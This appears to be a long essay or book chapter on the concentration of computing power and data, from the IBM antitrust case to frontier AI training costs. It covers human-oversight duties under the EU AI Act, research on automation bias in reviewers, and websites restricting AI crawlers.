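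The government also lost evidence. Control Data, a rival that was suing IBM separately, had built a large database of IBM's alleged misconduct and was sharing it with the Justice Department. In 1973 IBM settled with Control Data, which agreed to hand over the database, and IBM destroyed it immediately. The legal scholar Tim Wu tells this story in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2020). The government had the power to sue, but it got some of its best information from a company with its own interests, which IBM could satisfy with a settlement.

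Wu thinks the suit changed IBM's behaviour even though no court ever ruled on it, so he disagrees with the many lawyers who concluded that large antitrust cases against technology companies were futile. His best evidence is IBM's decision to stop selling hardware and software only as a package. IBM's general counsel warned that the company would lose if it had to defend the practice, and in late 1968 Thomas Watson Jr., who ran the company, decided to separate the two, hoping to head off the suit. In June 1969 IBM offered seventeen programs for separate lease. Watson's memoirs and other insiders' accounts support this explanation of his motive. The threat of a lawsuit very probably brought forward the growth of an independent software industry, though one might have developed anyway as smaller computers spread and IBM's standard machines gave programmers a common target.

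The connection with the personal computer is less certain. By the late 1970s Apple and others were selling computers for under $2,000, whereas a decade earlier IBM's cheapest machine had cost more than $100,000. IBM decided to enter this market in 1980 and had a product within a year. It usually made everything itself, but for this product it bought the processor from Intel, the disk drive from Seagate and the operating system from Microsoft, then a small start-up. Microsoft kept the right to sell the same system to IBM's competitors. Other companies worked out how to copy IBM's one proprietary piece of code, and soon many manufacturers were selling compatible machines.

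The head of IBM's team said he chose outside parts to save time. Wu accepts this, but points out that an exclusive licence from Microsoft would have taken no longer. He cites historians who think IBM's fear of antitrust trouble was one reason it did not insist on exclusivity. He also says IBM turned down an offer of 10% of Microsoft in 1986, four years after the case ended, because it worried about appearing overbearing. IBM had other motives too, including bad experiences developing operating systems, so nobody can tell how much difference the lawsuit made.

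Levy and Weizer argue in *System Error* that the suit also raised computer prices. This is plausible, since a company that fears looking too dominant has less reason to cut prices to win more customers. Wu himself describes lawyers who controlled what IBM's managers could say in meetings, and developers who could not buy a competitor's machine to study it.

The personal computer gave users their own processing and storage, and owners could run programs without asking the manufacturer. Some control remained concentrated, however. Dozens of companies could make the machines because they all bought the same operating system from Microsoft, which gained much of the position that IBM had lost.

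### How web platforms grew large

Online services became concentrated more because of economics than because of the internet's design. The internet linked thousands of independent networks with no centre, and anyone with a server could open a website, which made concentration look unlikely.

One reason is the cost of serving an extra user. A search engine has to copy and index the web whether it has a thousand users or a billion, while answering one more search costs almost nothing. If F is the fixed cost, c the cost of serving one user and q the number of users, then:

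average cost per user = F/q + c

If, for example, the fixed cost were $1 billion a year, a service with 100 million users would have to recover $10 a year from each user, ignoring c, while one with a billion users would have to recover only $1. The larger service could spend more on quality or charge advertisers less, and the smaller one could not match it without losing money.

Network effects add to this advantage. A service has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. Ten users of a messaging service can form 45 pairs, and 100 users can form 4,950. Most pairs will never exchange a message, so the service's value grows more slowly than the number of pairs, but newcomers still have good reason to join the service their friends use. An app store has an indirect network effect, because more buyers attract more developers, whose apps then attract more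 buyers.

Switching costs then discourage people and companies from leaving. Someone who leaves a social network loses contacts and old photographs, and a company that changes its cloud provider may have to rewrite its software. In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur showed how such advantages can produce lock-in, in which one technology takes the whole market and keeps it, even if it gained its early lead by chance.

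A simplified version of his model, with invented numbers, has two services, A and B. Half of all newcomers prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each newcomer values the preferred service at 10 points and the other at 5, and adds 0.1 points to each service for every person already using it. At first everyone chooses the service they prefer, so the lead shifts back and forth at random. Eventually one service, say A, gets more than 50 users ahead. A's larger network then outweighs the 5-point preference for B, and every newcomer from that point joins A, including those who prefer B.

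The model also puts a number on Collingridge's idea of entrenchment. When A is 60 users ahead, somebody would have to offer newcomers who prefer B just over 1 point each to get them to choose it. When A is 1,000 users ahead, the offer would have to be more than 95 points each. An overseer who waits to see which service wins would therefore have to offer much more.

Lock-in is weaker where people can easily use two services at once, as they can with search engines. Large services such as AOL and MySpace have also collapsed, and in the 2000s many people concluded that no technology company could stay dominant for long. Wu points out that IBM's decline, often cited as an example of this, happened under pressure from a lawsuit. He adds that the technology industry has since consolidated into far fewer large companies.

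### What extra user data is worth

Search engines also learn from their users. When people repeatedly skip the first result and click on the third, the engine can move the third one up. Better results bring in more users, whose clicks improve the results further. If this loop had no limit, the largest search engine would keep drawing further ahead of the others.

Kasy (2025), in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, explains that more data reduces the errors a prediction method makes by mistaking chance patterns for real ones, but each further batch helps less. Suppose a search engine is estimating what share of people prefer one result to another, and the true share is about half. Its estimate is typically off by 5 percentage points after 100 searches, 0.5 points after 10,000, and 0.05 points after a million. Users would hardly notice the improvement from 0.5 to 0.05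 points.

Smaller search engines are at a greater disadvantage on rare searches. Suppose a large engine receives a common query a million times and an unusual one 100 times, and a rival has one-hundredth of the traffic. The rival receives the common query 10,000 times, which is plenty, but the unusual one only once, so it can learn almost nothing about how to answer it.

Several economists have tried to measure how much user data improves search results. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker studied what happened when search engines changed how long they kept users' records, partly under pressure from European regulators. In 2017 they reported little evidence that shorter storage made results less accurate. In 2018 Maximilian Schaefer, Geza Sapi and Szabolcs Lorincz used a search engine's query logs to show that results improved as data on earlier searches accumulated, and improved much faster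 when the engine had information about the individual user. In 2022 Tobias Klein and colleagues found that a small engine could produce non-personalised results about as good as Google's when it had enough data. Most of the difference in overall quality between the two engines came from less popular searches.

These findings are fairly consistent, because old records of common searches add little, so deleting them does little harm, whereas a small engine has too few records of unusual searches. The total amount of data a company holds is therefore a poor guide to its advantage, and a regulator would learn more from finding out which searches its rivals have too little data to learn from. The value of Google's data to its rivals later became an issue in the American court case over its search business.

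### Rented computers

In 2006 Amazon began renting out storage and processing over the internet. Customers paid for what they used and no longer had to buy enough machines for their busiest day. Werbach reports that SmugMug, a photo-hosting company with more than 150,000 paying customers, saved $500,000 in storage costs by moving to Amazon's machines. Cloud computing made many software businesses easier to enter, because a start-up could rent machines with a credit card.

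Cloud computing also returned ownership of the machines to a small number of owners. A large cloud provider can keep its computers busier than a single customer could, because its customers' busy hours fall at different times. It also spreads the cost of buildings and engineers over all its customers. By 2011, according to Werbach, a provider such as Google had about as many servers as there were machines connected to the whole internet in 1995.

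Werbach saw this as a new form of the 1960s computer utility, and he wanted the FCC to return to the old questions of access to communication lines, reliability, control over users' data, and openness about how providers manage their networks. The earlier decision to keep computing outside utility regulation had protected small companies from AT&T. By 2011 the same approach also exempted some very large companies that others depended on.

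### Deep learning and the price of scale

Deep learning trains networks with many layers of simple calculating units. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto used it to win a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They trained their network, AlexNet, in less than a week on two graphics cards made for computer games. Graphics cards suited the work because they carry out many simple calculations at once. At this point, a university group with ordinary equipment could build the best image-recognition system in the world.

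Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) report in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that the compute used to train models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Over ten years, that is twenty doublings, or roughly a millionfold increase. Moore's law, usually understood as a doubling every two years, gives a 32-fold increase over the same period. Developers had to make up the difference with more chips, more specialised chips and longer training runs, most of which cost money.

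Scaling laws gave companies a reason to spend it. These are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predict how well a model will perform from its size and the amount of data it learns from. Kasy recounts how researchers at OpenAI published an influential version in 2020, and how a team at Google DeepMind revised it in 2022:

L(N, D) = A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28 + L₀

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A and B are constants, and L₀ is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove, because language is never fully predictable.

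Because the exponents are small, progress requires large increases in model size and data. Halving the first term takes a model about 7.7 times as large, and halving the second takes about 12 times as much data. Training compute grows with the product of model size and data, so halving both terms takes about 90 times as much compute. The returns diminish, but investors can still commit large sums because the returns are predictable.

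A common rule of thumb for the amount of compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

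At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a reasonable working speed for an Nvidia H100, the run needs about 219,000 chip-hours. The table compares this run with one of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 317 times as large, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour.

| | GPT-3 | A run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | about 219,000 | about 69 million |
| Rent at $2 an hour | about $440,000 | about $140 million |
| Time on 1,000 chips | about 9 days | about 8 years |

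These figures are not OpenAI's actual costs, because it used older and slower chips in 2020. They also leave out staff, data, experiments and failed runs. Money alone is not enough for the larger run. To finish it in a month, a developer would need close to 100,000 chips working together (last row) and engineers who know how to keep them running.

Kasy concludes that a company could not win the commercial race through clever algorithms alone and had to acquire massive amounts of compute and data. Algorithms still matter, because the formula describes only one family of methods and a better method can reach the same performance with less compute. But a company with more chips can also use the better method, and can test more ideas to find it.

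OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit organisation that hoped to work without needing to generate a financial return. In 2019 it created a company with capped profits so that it could invest faster in compute and staff. According to Kasy, it had raised $57.9 billion by July 2025.

### The divide between industry and universities

For decades universities did much of the basic research in AI while companies developed applications. According to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, a few private companies have begun to erase this division. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) named the change the "compute divide" in *The De-democratization of AI*. They analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and compared the years before and after 2012, when deep learning's success surprised most of the field. After 2012, large technology companies and the world's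 top 50 universities increased their presence at major AI conferences. Lower-ranked universities fell behind, so the divide also exists among universities.

To find out who trained the largest models, Besiroglu and colleagues started with a dataset of about 650 notable models. They left out those that qualified only because many people used them, since companies reach users more easily and including these models would have exaggerated industry's role. They counted a model as large if it ranked in the top quarter of models of its time by compute. University groups working alone produced about 65% of large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Companies working alone produced about 81% in 2022. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one.

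Industry's lead also grew by other measures. Its share of the ten largest models by parameter count, averaged over three years, rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. On 20 standard tests of AI performance, companies, alone or with universities, had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. Industry was less dominant in publishing. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. However, *Who is leading in AI* (2023) reports that articles involving companies receive about twice as many citations as others.

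In 2021, American government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. Academic demand for graphics processors on Canada's national computing service has grown 25-fold since 2013, and in recent years the service has met only a fifth of that demand. Neil Thompson, who studied the shift with Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out.

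A lack of money does not explain all of the decline. Besiroglu and colleagues note that academic research is more varied and often needs little compute, and that a small improvement to a well-understood method may interest a company more than a scientist. They also found that the more often papers on a topic mention compute, the smaller the share of purely academic work on that topic. This correlation could arise because academics cannot afford such topics or because they prefer others. The equipment gap is clearer, since in papers from a leading conference in 2021, teams with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams had. The divide may be narrower in China, where government-sponsored laboratories have trained large models.

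### Fewer independent experts

Companies hired many of the people who might have examined their systems from outside. In 2004, 21% of new computer science PhDs specialising in AI at North American universities went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Companies' hiring of AI professors also rose eightfold from 2006, much faster than the number of computer science professors. Companies were taking a much larger share of new experts, although the total number in academia may not have fallen, because the field was growing. Regulators hiring AI experts had to compete with the salaries and computing resources that companies offered.

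An expert who works for a company can still be a good critic of it. Besiroglu and colleagues expect companies to be better at studying how a system behaves among large numbers of real users, which outsiders seldom get to see. Companies also have commercial reasons to find faults in their products, but these may be too weak when customers cannot judge the risks, when the harm falls on society in general, or when being first to market pays better than careful testing.

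Employees can also face pressure. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. One of its authors, who then worked at Google, reportedly lost her job over it. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that academics, particularly those with tenure, are better placed to publish such work. One case is not enough to tell how often companies punish criticism, but it is a reason for overseers to want some critics who are not paid by the developer.

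To check a model, outside critics also need its code, among other things. Besiroglu and colleagues studied 94 conference papers that presented new models and recorded whether the researchers had published their code. About 81% of purely academic teams had, compared with an estimated figure of roughly 49% for teams made up only of industry researchers. The size of the gap, estimated at about 32 percentage points, is uncertain because the sample is small.

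As training became too expensive for them, many academics turned to models that companies had released. Google published its language model BERT in 2018, and by 2021 about 3% of papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, studied it or experimented on it. When a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model, outsiders can look for faults without paying for the training. But the developer chooses which models to release, so researchers may know an older public model well but know little about the one most people use.

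The divide was still very wide at the start of 2026, a few months after Kasy wrote that the race for scale made it impossible for non-commercial organisations to compete. A university with a large grant could by then have rented enough chips to repeat GPT-3's training run for about $440,000. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At the speed assumed in the table, these could do the same arithmetic in about eight minutes, and 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two days, if none of them had to serve users.

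## Human oversight becomes a legal duty, 2013 to 2026

As companies took over the training of large AI models, campaigners and lawmakers tried to define human control over automated systems. Wiener had wanted unions and the public to understand automatic machines and have a say in their use. The new rules mostly concerned one person who watches a particular system and can override it. An influential version of this narrower idea came from a debate about weapons.

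### Meaningful human control

An autonomous weapon, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 began to argue that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and diplomats discussing such weapons at the United Nations took up the phrase. Governments could easily agree on it because nobody had defined it precisely. The philosopher Peter Asaro thought a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The scholar Mark Roorda thought commanders who followed NATO's existing targeting procedures could keep control even if nobody took part at the moment of attack.

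In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed defining meaningful human control by two requirements, which they called tracking and tracing. They argued that a person's presence is not enough, since an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on has neither the information nor the options to control anything.

A system meets the tracking requirement if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If the facts changed so that people had reason to act differently, the system would act differently too. One of their examples is a program trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It had learned to detect snow, and it did well because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the difference that mattered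 to its users.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system both understands what it can do and recognises that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an organisation can fail this test without anybody intending harm. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets both conditions.

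This definition allows control from a distance, so it does not require a human decision before every attack. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that existing military practice was good enough, because a commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, its software's resistance to tampering and its operators' training, among other things. They also argued that users have a duty to check a system before relying on it, and that designers have a duty to make this possible.

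Meaningful human control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may be fully in control of it. The reasons a system tracks may be those of its designers or lawmakers rather than its operator. A hospital's AI tool could therefore meet both requirements because its vendor understands it and accepts responsibility, even if the hospital can change nothing. The definition identifies a lack of human control but does not specify who should have that control.

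### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, made human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and decisions on eligibility for public benefits, and AI in products under Annex I that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 14* places the main duty on the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and the setting in which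 people use it.

The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables the deployer's overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
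- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

As an extra check on systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

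The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's own duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the public authority.

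Together these articles cover much of what an overseer needs, including information, authority and a way to stop the system. They are weaker on results, because Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors for overseers to catch and requires only that they be able to remain aware of automation bias.

### When the duty applies

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. Most of the duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. Article 14 and the deployer's duties in Article 26 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would enforce and assess compliance.

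Systems already in use before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private company could keep an unchanged older system outside the rules indefinitely.

The same regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, also made two changes that affect overseers. Companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Commission can also limit the oversight requirements for products such as medical devices where existing product law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify these cases, so hospitals do not yet know exactly which rules will apply to them.

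### Green's objection

Ben Green had already questioned whether such duties could work. He reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms (Green 2021, revised until late 2022). Some restricted fully automated decisions, as the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does. Others stressed that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, or called for "meaningful" human involvement.

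Green found evidence suggesting that people cannot do the job these policies give them. As a result, Green concluded, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors escape responsibility for the harm. *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that a company can avoid the GDPR's restrictions by setting up a human review department, which moves the burden to reviewers with little power. European data protection authorities had warned in their guidance that a token human check does not count, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a reviewer who agrees with the machine has thought about the case.

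Green's alternative is institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. This moves the main decision to a point when refusing is still easy, as Collingridge would have wanted. But the agency would need the vendor's help to test the algorithm, and approval of one version of the model would provide little evidence about a later one. Lawmakers have mostly kept to individual review. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

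### How often people defer to automated advice

Experimenters can measure deference to machines by giving people wrong advice that appears to come from one. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell less, from 82% to 46%, but the drop was still large. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Rarer mistakes might be even harder to catch, because a reviewer who has seen a thousand good suggestions has little reason to doubt the next one.

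Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered recommendations. The trial shows that errors can get past trained doctors, but it was small and used no real patients. It also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

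Green's older evidence includes police use of live facial recognition in London, where the researchers Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed a series of trials. The system produced 42 matches that they could assess. Officers rejected 16 of them, lost four people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Only eight of those stopped were people the police were looking for, so the officers' checks prevented some mistaken stops but allowed 14.

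A reviewer can also make results worse by disagreeing too often. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of those errors but wrongly overrides 4% of the 950 correct answers. That removes 25 errors and adds 38, so the total rises from 50 to 63. As systems become more accurate, reviewers have to be more selective to improve results, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers they could wrongly override.

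### The case for better individual oversight

Defenders of individual oversight reply that these failures come from poor working conditions, which organisations can improve. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose matching the form of oversight to the risk. For a low-risk task, such as processing reports of minor side effects in a drug trial, a person can monitor the system and step in when it flags a problem. When a system selects patients for a trial, a researcher should check its choices before anyone acts on them. For the most sensitive decisions, people should keep final authority over the whole operation. They also argue that reviewers need rigorous training, regular checks on their work and enough independence to challenge the system.

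Some experimental evidence supports this. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, for example by having them decide for themselves before they saw it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an employer that wants fast, contented reviewers has a reason to avoid them.

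Kandikatla and Radeljić offer a framework but no experiment of their own. They acknowledge that review causes delays, which can matter in an emergency, and that companies' interests may leave reviewers little room to override anything. They also discuss the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. Their position is partly compatible with Green's, since he would accept oversight backed by evidence, but they differ over whether an organisation should have to produce that evidence before it uses the system. Green's demand for evidence beforehand seems reasonable for decisions that are hard to reverse, given how easily trained doctors followed bad advice.

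### A benefits office that rents its model

Even a careful and independent reviewer can correct only what they have the power to change. Suppose a benefits office rents a tool from a software vendor to assess applications. The tool sends each application to a general-purpose language model, which its developer runs on a cloud company's computers. The model returns a recommendation with reasons, and a caseworker makes the decision. In a typical arrangement, the powers might be divided among these parties as follows.

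| | Caseworker | Benefits office | Vendor, model developer or cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | One application, the recommendation and the reasons given | Decisions by all caseworkers, appeals, and any logs it holds | Training data, model parameters, internal tests, and faults that other customers report |
| Change | The decision in that case | Staffing, second checks, and settings that the vendor makes available | The tool's built-in instructions, the model version and its training |
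| Stop | Use of the recommendation in that case | Use of the tool in the office | The service to every customer |

The caseworker has everything Article 14 lists that concerns a single decision. The reasons on the screen may still be misleading, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that does not describe how it reached its answer.

Patterns across many cases are harder to see. Suppose that 20 caseworkers each handle 50 applications a week, and that the model recommends refusing 40 eligible people out of the 1,000. If the caseworkers catch half of these errors, 20 people a week lose money they are owed. Then the developer updates the model, and wrong refusals rise to 120, mostly among people with irregular incomes. If the caseworkers still catch half, 60 people a week lose money. Each caseworker now corrects an average of three errors a week instead of one, which could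 easily pass for chance. The office could see total corrections rise from 20 to 60 if it pooled its records, but the uncaught errors would appear only if claimants appealed.

The office can then suspend the tool, but this may create a backlog. If an application takes 45 minutes with the tool and 90 without it, and the office employs only enough people for the faster pace, half of the week's 1,000 applications will go unprocessed. The legal power to stop remains the same but becomes harder to use, which is Collingridge's entrenchment on the scale of a single office. Suspending the tool also does nothing for claimants at other offices that use it. Only the vendor can move all its customers to a different model, and only the developer can retrain the one that failed.

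### Whether the duty lies where the control lies

If the office buys a finished tool, the law divides the duties fairly sensibly. The vendor, as the provider, must design the tool for oversight, while the office must supply capable staff, monitor the tool and suspend it when necessary. The office has to keep logs only if they are under its control. This limit is reasonable, but it may leave the office without the records it needs. The vendor may also be unable to retrain the model, so the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the vendor and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the vendor needs to comply.

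The division works less well if the office builds the tool itself on a rented general-purpose model. Under Article 25, anyone who puts such a system to a high-risk use becomes its legal provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies this rule to a company that uses a rented language model to rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider even though it has not changed the model. The paper comes from CERRE, a Brussels think tank, and belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. By the paper's reasoning, the benefits office would have to meet the design duties in Article 14 for a system whose central part it cannot inspect or retrain.

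The original provider must then give the new provider technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The 2026 amendments spelled out these duties and added fines for breaching them. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. It is fair that a company should not have to support a use it has forbidden, but the exemption also lets the stronger party avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its terms. An office with many suppliers could find one that accepts the duty, but if there are few, they might all include the same sentence. The separate requirement for a written agreement has no exemption of this kind, but the office would still have to negotiate that agreement with a much larger company.

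It is also uncertain when an updated system needs a new assessment. CERRE considers a vendor that replaces the model in its recruitment tool with a newer one, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether this counts as a substantial modification, and so requires a new assessment, depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated such a change. Vendors have some choice over how broadly to define that original assessment, so they can influence how often the tool must be reassessed. The rules fit even less well when a general-purpose assistant with access to an organisation's systems starts doing high-risk work on its own, because they are written for cases where a person or company changes the system's purpose.

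In CERRE's hospital example, by contrast, control is spread over several vendors. One AI system scores patients' risk before surgery. Another uses the score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. A fourth uses the third's output to help allocate beds. The scoring system's vendor then recalibrates it under a plan that the assessment already covers, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The same score now means something slightly different, so the ward alarm may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. Each vendor may have met its own duties. The hospital is best placed to notice that the systems no longer work together properly, and it can switch the alarm off, but it needs one of the vendors to fix it.

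## Who can obtain data and reach users, 2023 to 2026

The benefits office had to accept its suppliers' terms because it had few to choose from. A new supplier would need data to train or adapt a model, and a way to reach customers. Between 2023 and 2026, many websites began to refuse AI companies' crawlers or charge them for access. In those years, courts and regulators tried to make Google share its search data and Meta open WhatsApp to rival chatbots.

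### Four sources of training data

*Data Focus and Control of Digital Infrastructures*, a short draft on competition in AI, divides training data into open, commercial, user and synthetic data. Open data is whatever can be collected freely with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them. The non-profit Common Crawl has published such copies since 2008, so a university can train on hundreds of billions of pages without running its own crawler. Commercial data, such as copyrighted books and news archives, is available to developers that can pay for a licence. User data is a record of what people click, ask and correct, and in practice only the company that runs the service has it. Synthetic data is the output of other models. Anyone who can run a capable model can make it, though some providers, including OpenAI, forbid customers from training competing models on the output.

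Developers need different data at different stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers use smaller sets of examples and ratings to train the model to follow instructions and do particular tasks. According to the draft, scraped pages are much less useful for post-training, so companies with many users, such as Google in search and Meta in social media, have an advantage.

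Evidence from the American case against Google complicates this argument. Google considered pre-training its Gemini models on records of what people search for and click, but decided it wasn't worth doing. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI testified that their companies don't use such records for pre-training either. A company can therefore have far more user data than its rivals without having a better chatbot.

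### Websites close to AI crawlers

A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. The file has no legal force, but all the major search engines respect it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large audit of how websites' instructions to AI crawlers had changed over time. It came from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers who trace where training data comes from.

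Longpre and colleagues started from three public training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, all made from Common Crawl's copies of web pages. From each they took the 2,000 websites that supplied the most text, about 3,950 different sites in all. They also drew 10,000 sites at random from the ten million that appear in all three collections. They used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to get monthly copies of the sites' robots.txt files and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt file completely blocked at least one crawler run by any of five AI developers, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive.

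The share of text in the full collections that was restricted in this sense rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sites it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the collection, and among news sites from 3% to nearly 45%. The increase began just after OpenAI and Google gave their AI crawlers names, which let websites refuse them individually. Terms of service were stricter, restricting crawling for 45% of the text in C4, but most crawlers ignore them.

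These figures overstate how much text had become unavailable to everybody, because one blocked crawler was enough for a site to count. The largest sites in C4 treated the crawlers very differently:

| Crawler | Share of text closed to it, April 2024 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google's AI crawler | 9.8% |
| Cohere | 4.9% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
| Internet Archive | 3.2% |
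| Google Search | 1.0% |

Less famous developers had an advantage here because websites had not thought to block them. But many sites had also blocked Common Crawl, which universities and small companies depend on. A new robots.txt file doesn't remove copies already made, so the restrictions mainly affect developers that need recent pages.

News publishers continued to close their sites to AI crawlers after the audit ended. Nicolas Steinacker-Olsztyn, Devashish Gosain and Ha Dao found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Only 9% of the misinformation sites they examined blocked any. A developer that obeys robots.txt may therefore collect less news, and the news it does collect may be less reliable.

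### Licences, charges and a crawler that sites need

Publishers that refused free crawling could sell access. In 2024 Google agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit a reported $60 million a year, and OpenAI signed a five-year agreement with News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, reportedly worth more than $250 million. A payment of $60 million is about 0.1% of the $57.9 billion that OpenAI had raised by mid-2025, but 60% of the funds of a start-up with $100 million.

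Buying copies can cost much less than licensing. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on printed books it had bought and scanned, but could not build a permanent library from pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over the pirated copies, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. A large developer can survive a settlement of this size, but it would bankrupt most small ones.

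Charging AI crawlers could let smaller websites sell access to their data. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that let sites set a price for each visit. If sites charged a tenth of a cent per page, for example, copying ten billion pages would cost $10 million. Cloudflare's system lets publishers enforce a refusal, which a robots.txt file cannot do, but it also makes many of them dependent on one more intermediary.

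Google can often avoid paying because websites want its search crawler to visit. A publisher that blocks this crawler loses its place in Google's results and the readers it brings, which is probably why the largest sites had closed only 1% of their text to it. Publishers can use a separate setting, Google-Extended, to keep their pages out of Gemini's training. But this setting does not keep pages out of the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results, which draw on what the search crawler collects.

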